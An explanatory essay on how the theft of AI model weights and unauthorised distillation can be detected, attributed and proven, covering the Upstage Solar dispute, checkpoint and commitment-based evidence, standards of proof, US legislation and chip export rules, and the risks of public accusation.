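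Some of Solar's resemblance to GLM was deliberate. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that Upstage studied several successful models and stayed close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b when choosing how many experts to use. Upstage made other choices itself, including a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens to suit Korean text. Similar architectures are a reason to check the weights, but they don't show that anyone copied the weights.

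### Training logs as a defence

Upstage denied the accusation. On 2 January 2026, it held a public session in Seoul where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and curves showing how the model's errors had fallen.

The start of such a curve is informative. A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary a roughly equal probability. For Solar's vocabulary, the usual measure of error should therefore begin near

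$$\ln(196{,}608) \approx 12.2$$

A copied model's error would normally start much lower, because the model can already predict text. But if a company copied GLM's layers and started with new embeddings for its own vocabulary, the error could also start around 12. It should then fall much faster than a new model's, since the copied layers would need little training. An examiner should therefore look at the whole curve, not just its first point.

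The amount of computing power also has to make sense. Upstage's technical report gives 480 Nvidia B200 chips, about three months, 20 trillion tokens, and 12 billion weights used per token. At six operations per weight for each token, the training would take

$$6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Over 90 days, each chip would have to perform about $3.9 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly a sixth of the speed that Nvidia advertises. That is achievable, so Upstage's account is at least physically plausible. If the chips had needed to run at ten times the advertised speed, the logs would have been false.

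The checkpoints are the most valuable records because a consistent series of them would be very hard to fake, while a company could easily invent a log or a curve. An examiner can compare the earliest checkpoints with the alleged source. If Upstage had started from GLM's weights, the match should be strongest there, before further training moved the weights away. The examiner can also resume training from one checkpoint with the recorded data and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

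KoreaTechDesk reports a claim from the session that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters (weights) matched GLM's and the other 99.9996% were unique. A low share of exactly matching weights would be poor evidence of independence, because fine-tuning can shift nearly every weight slightly. The figure may also be a misunderstanding, and Kim may have meant that the accusation concerned only a tiny part of the model. Solar's 48 layers each have two sets of 4,096 scaling factors, or 393,216 in total, which is about 0.0004% of its 102.6 billion weights.

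The science ministry ordered an additional check before its first evaluation. In mid-January it let Upstage continue to the next round, along with LG AI Research and SK Telecom. It eliminated Naver Cloud, partly because that company's model used an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Because the ministry was willing to reject a model for reusing weights, its decision to advance Upstage meaningfully supports Upstage's account.

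Huawei could defend Pangu Pro MoE in the same way. If it trained the model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, as it says, it should have had early checkpoints that look nothing like Qwen 2.5. It could show these to an independent examiner without publishing its training data. The final weights are already public, so the examiner could confirm that the checkpoints lead to the released model.

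## From a matching model to a named thief

A match between two models shows that they share a training history. To name a thief, investigators also have to work out which model came first, who copied the weights, how the copy reached its publisher, and whether a government was behind the theft.

### An upload by greyheron

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in March and uses it only internally. In September, someone with the username greyheron posts an open-weight model on a sharing site without explaining where it came from. The developer compares the posted model with all its private models and finds that it overwhelmingly matches the March model, even though somebody has fine-tuned it and reordered its hidden units.

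The match alone doesn't rule out that both models were built from the same open-weight model, or show which came first. The developer therefore also checks the file against public models and presents the versions of its own model that it saved during training.

If the developer plants a different mark in each server's copy, the mark in greyheron's file might lead to a machine at a cloud partner that loaded the model on 12 May. The developer's engineers, the partner's staff and anyone who had broken into the partner's network could all have copied the file from that machine. Whoever copied it may then have sold it. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its model, so a developer shouldn't start by assuming a break-in.

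Greyheron may have downloaded the model from a forum, where it was posted under another name, without knowing it was stolen. The reordered units suggest that someone wanted to hide the model's origin, but some compression methods also reorder or rotate weights. A message or a payment would be much better evidence of what greyheron knew. That knowledge matters a great deal in a case against greyheron, but much less in a case against a state.

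Now suppose the partner's logs show an intruder on 12 May using malware that security firms associate with a hacking group, and several governments have linked this group to a foreign intelligence service. The table gives an illustrative probability for each claim, assuming the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file comes from the same training run as the March model | Comparison of weights | An unknown shared ancestor | 99.9% |
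| The developer's model came first | Saved versions; dated records | Forged records | 99% |
| The hacking group took it | Planted mark; logs; malware | An insider or a second intruder used the same machine | 80% |
| The group works for the intelligence service | Past operations; intelligence | Other hackers share or imitate its tools | 90% |
| The service ordered this theft | Intercepted messages; informants | The hackers acted for their own profit | 70% |

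The probability that all five are true is

$$0.999 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50$$

So even with a nearly certain match, there is only an even chance that this intelligence service ordered the theft. A perfect comparison of weights would raise that chance by about 0.05 percentage points. If an informant's evidence raised the last figure to 95%, the chance that the service ordered the theft would rise to 68%.

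### Attributing the break-in

The last three rows are an ordinary problem in cybersecurity. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty about how the attackers got in, what kind of operation they were running, and who was responsible and why. They object to treating it as either solved or impossible. Technical evidence is most useful for explaining how the attackers got in, while judgements about responsibility depend more on politics and other intelligence. Rid and Buchanan also favour publishing more detail, partly because outsiders can then find mistakes.

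Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise, because victims investigate harder and ambitious operations give attackers more chances to make mistakes. That is somewhat encouraging for frontier models, since few digital thefts would matter more to the victim's government, but it only helps if the victim notices the theft.

Attackers can also plant false clues. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but the security company Kaspersky showed that one of these traces was forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A model thief could plant a false clue by fine-tuning the stolen copy to call itself Qwen.

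Even correctly identifying the hackers may not show whom they were working for. The security company FireEye reported in 2019 that a group it called APT41 spied for the Chinese state and also hacked video-game companies for its members' own profit. If a group like this stole a model, the government might have ordered the theft, bought the model afterwards, or never heard about it.

Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) sets out ten degrees of state responsibility, from attacks that a government forbids and tries to stop, to attacks that it carries out itself. "Awareness", the word NSA, CISA and FBI chose for the distillation campaigns, falls near the lower end of that scale. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control,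 so knowing about a campaign and doing nothing isn't enough.

### Proving a match without giving away the model

A victim needs evidence to convince others of its accusation, but sharing that evidence can do harm. Publishing the original weights would give the model to everyone, and revealing secret questions would let other thieves block them. If the evidence came from a spy or a tapped network, revealing the source could get the spy arrested or the tap removed.

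The problem with the weights is less serious in greyheron's case because an altered copy is already public, but the developer still has to protect the unaltered version. Confirming the match would also tell every hacking group that an obscure file is an unreleased frontier model worth downloading.

The developer can register its weights in advance, as it can its secret questions. It cuts the weight file into pieces, computes a hash of each one, and then hashes the results in pairs,

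$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}})$$

until a single hash is left to publish. A 3.6-terabyte file cut into $2^{20}$ pieces gives pieces of about 3.4 megabytes each. To prove later that one piece was in the original, the developer reveals the piece and 20 hashes, which take up only 640 bytes.

This lets the developer reveal just part of its model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one layer was usually enough for an overwhelming match. One layer of a 90-layer model is about 1% of the model, which is far too little to run. An examiner could compare that layer with greyheron's file and check that it belongs to a model the developer had committed to in March.

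A thief could publish a commitment like this for a stolen copy on the day of the theft, so a developer should also commit to the versions it saves during training. Companies such as Nvidia already use similar cryptography to sign the models they publish, so that users can check the files. No frontier developer appears to have published dated commitments to its unreleased models, although the cost would be trivial.

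If the suspect's model is private too, a trusted examiner can compare the two models in a secure facility. Courts already do something similar when they let outside experts inspect a company's source code on an isolated computer under a confidentiality order. The examiner should control the machines used for the comparison. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided, and in November 2024 OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of their results. The American and British government institutes that test models before release would be natural candidates for examiner, though a Chinese company would be unlikely to consider them neutral.

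With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer wouldn't have to show anyone the weights. It would run the comparison itself and produce a short proof that it did the calculation correctly on the file it had committed to. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani et al., 2023) demonstrated this for reading a watermark from small neural networks. A frontier model would require much more computation, but the developer could limit the proof to one layer.

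None of these methods protects a spy. After Sony Pictures was hacked in 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within weeks but published so little evidence that many security experts doubted it. In 2018 the Justice Department released a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer, with details of email accounts, malware and network addresses. The early accusation looks right in hindsight, but the public waited nearly four years for evidence that could convince a sceptic.

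### What counts as proof

Evidence that justifies one decision can be too weak for another. A security team can lock an account on a weak suspicion because it can unlock the account the next day, but a court needs much stronger evidence to send someone to prison.

| Who decides | Usual standard | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| Company security team | Whatever the company chooses | Often well below 50% for a temporary block |
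| Intelligence agency that writes "likely" | Probability on an official scale | 55% to 80% |
| US officials who restrict exports to a company | "Reasonable cause to believe" | No official figure; can be below 50% |
| Civil court | More likely than not | Above 50% |
| Criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | No official figure; many judges suggest 90% or more |

The intelligence scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rules for American intelligence analysis. If the three agencies used "likely" in this sense, they left a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government wasn't aware of the distillation.

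"High confidence" is a separate measure of how good the sources and reasoning are. An analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. Anthropic wasn't bound by the directive when it expressed "high confidence" about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, so readers can't convert the phrase into a percentage.

The export standard applies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Just Security, officials need "specific and articulable facts", but these need only show a significant risk of future involvement in harmful activities. Just Security considers this a relatively low threshold, which the evidence about fake accounts appears to meet. Its article *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that the evidence behind a listing or sanctions usually stays secret and often includes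 classified intelligence, so outsiders usually can't see why the government was satisfied.

If there is an even chance that the intelligence service ordered the theft, the government could probably restrict exports to a company that supplied the hackers, but prosecutors could not convict anyone of stealing the model for the foreign government. They might still convict an insider at the cloud partner of ordinary trade-secret theft, which, as in Linwei Ding's case, doesn't require a connection to a state.

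### What the law reaches

Trade-secret law fits stolen weights well. The weights are valuable because competitors don't have them, and the developer takes steps to keep them secret. A court can also hold greyheron liable for acquiring the weights if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had stolen them.

People who download the file later are harder to hold liable, since many won't know where it came from and a trade secret may lose its legal protection once anyone can download it. A public accusation could make them easier to hold liable, because a company that kept using the file afterwards would struggle to claim it didn't know the file's origin.

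Distillation is much harder to treat as theft because the provider willingly sold the answers. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal commentary from Legal Layer, notes that American law expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out how a lawfully obtained product functions. It argues that a distiller loses this protection by knowingly breaking the provider's terms or getting around its access controls.

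The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used automated requests to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website. Each quote was free, but the appeals court held that taking so many could still be misappropriation of the database behind them. Legal Layer concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The competitor was rebuilding a database record by record, whereas a distiller trains a new model to behave similarly, and no court has yet extended the ruling to distillation.

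The provider's best argument is probably the use of fake accounts. The federal statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and opening thousands of accounts in false names is plainly misrepresentation. The provider would still have to identify a trade secret that the model's answers revealed.

Breach of contract is simpler to prove, since the major providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A reseller may have accepted Anthropic's terms when it opened the accounts, while the AI company that bought the answers never did.

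A copyright claim is weaker still, because a model's answers may have no human author, which American copyright law requires, and OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights it has in them to the user. The weights may also lack a human author, because an automatic process sets them. Criminal charges for unauthorised computer access may suit the fake accounts better, but Just Security points out that the United States would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

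### What Washington has done

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that avoids some of these difficulties by making distillation without permission a separate offence. As introduced, the bill (the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*) defines a "model extraction attack" as using fake credentials, evading access controls or breaching the provider's terms to query a closed American model without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume and timing of requests, coordination among accounts, and a correlation with another model's development. These are largely the signals Anthropic used in February.

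Despite the title, this definition fits the theft of a weight file badly. It covers "such querying", but a hacker who copies the file from a server doesn't query the model. Greyheron's supplier might therefore fall outside the definition, although the bill's introductory section mentions stolen weights.

Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. The bill sets no standard of proof for listing a company, and officials couldn't publish confidential information from the model's owner without the owner's permission. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays concerns that the list would depend too heavily on AI companies' disclosures, and that private terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions. Critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and want the definition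 of an attack limited to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

Both changes would improve the bill. As introduced, it would let a company define the offence in its terms, supply the evidence and veto its publication. The committee nevertheless approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. The page lists passage by the full House as pending.

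The day after the committee's vote, Michael Kratsios issued a White House memo promising to share information with American developers and "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* criticises the memo for lacking specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on distillers' access to chips.

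The memo also promised to help companies coordinate their defences. This is hard because lawyers worry that competitors who exchange information about customers may break antitrust law. Just Security recommends official guidance like the 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information. The proposed AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

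*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, and it has kept releasing some of the strongest open-weight models, so a listing alone is evidently not much of an obstacle.

The most forceful measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It restricts the use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres by companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that exporters also need new licences to sell such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule doesn't depend on proving who distilled what,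 so a Chinese company that has never distilled anything faces the same limits as Moonshot.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one source partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation. If that source is right, the delay is some of the best evidence yet that distillation mattered to Z.ai. But the explanation comes from one anonymous source, and on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times as large.

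### Accusing in public

A public accusation warns other possible victims and gives sharing sites a reason to remove the file. It can also bring forward witnesses, such as a customer who was offered the same model. Governments need to name a company if they want other countries to stop selling it chips or accounts. Kristen Eichensehr, in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), argues that governments that accuse other states should have to publish enough evidence for outsiders to corroborate the claim.

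An accusation with no consequences may teach the thief only which of its methods the victim can detect, but imposing consequences may bring retaliation. Chen and Li report that China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies over distillation, and Just Security considers limits on critical minerals the most serious option. Each disputed accusation also makes the next one easier to dismiss. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai already describes the American response to distillation as "a New Round of Technology Controls".

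A mistaken accusation can seriously harm an innocent person. In May 2015, American prosecutors charged the physicist Xiaoxing Xi with sending China the design of a protected laboratory device. Armed agents arrested him at home, and his university removed him as head of his department. The prosecutors dropped the case four months later, after experts explained that his drawings showed a different device. They had misread technical evidence, much as Sionic AI's chief did when he accused Upstage because of a misleading similarity score.

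If a correct accusation does good worth $B$ and a false one does harm worth $C$, accusing someone is worthwhile only when the probability $p$ that they did it satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good, $p$ has to exceed 80%. The claim that an intelligence service ordered the theft of greyheron's model is only 50% likely to be true, well below that threshold. But the claim that the file is a copy of the developer's model has a probability of about 98.9%, which would be enough even if the harm were 50 times the benefit.

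The developer can therefore say that the model is stolen without accusing a country. It could ask an independent examiner to confirm the match, tell the sharing site, and then announce the theft, adding that it doesn't yet know who took the model. An announcement would draw attention to the file, so the developer might first ask the site to remove it quietly. Staying quiet helps much less if thousands of people have already downloaded the file.
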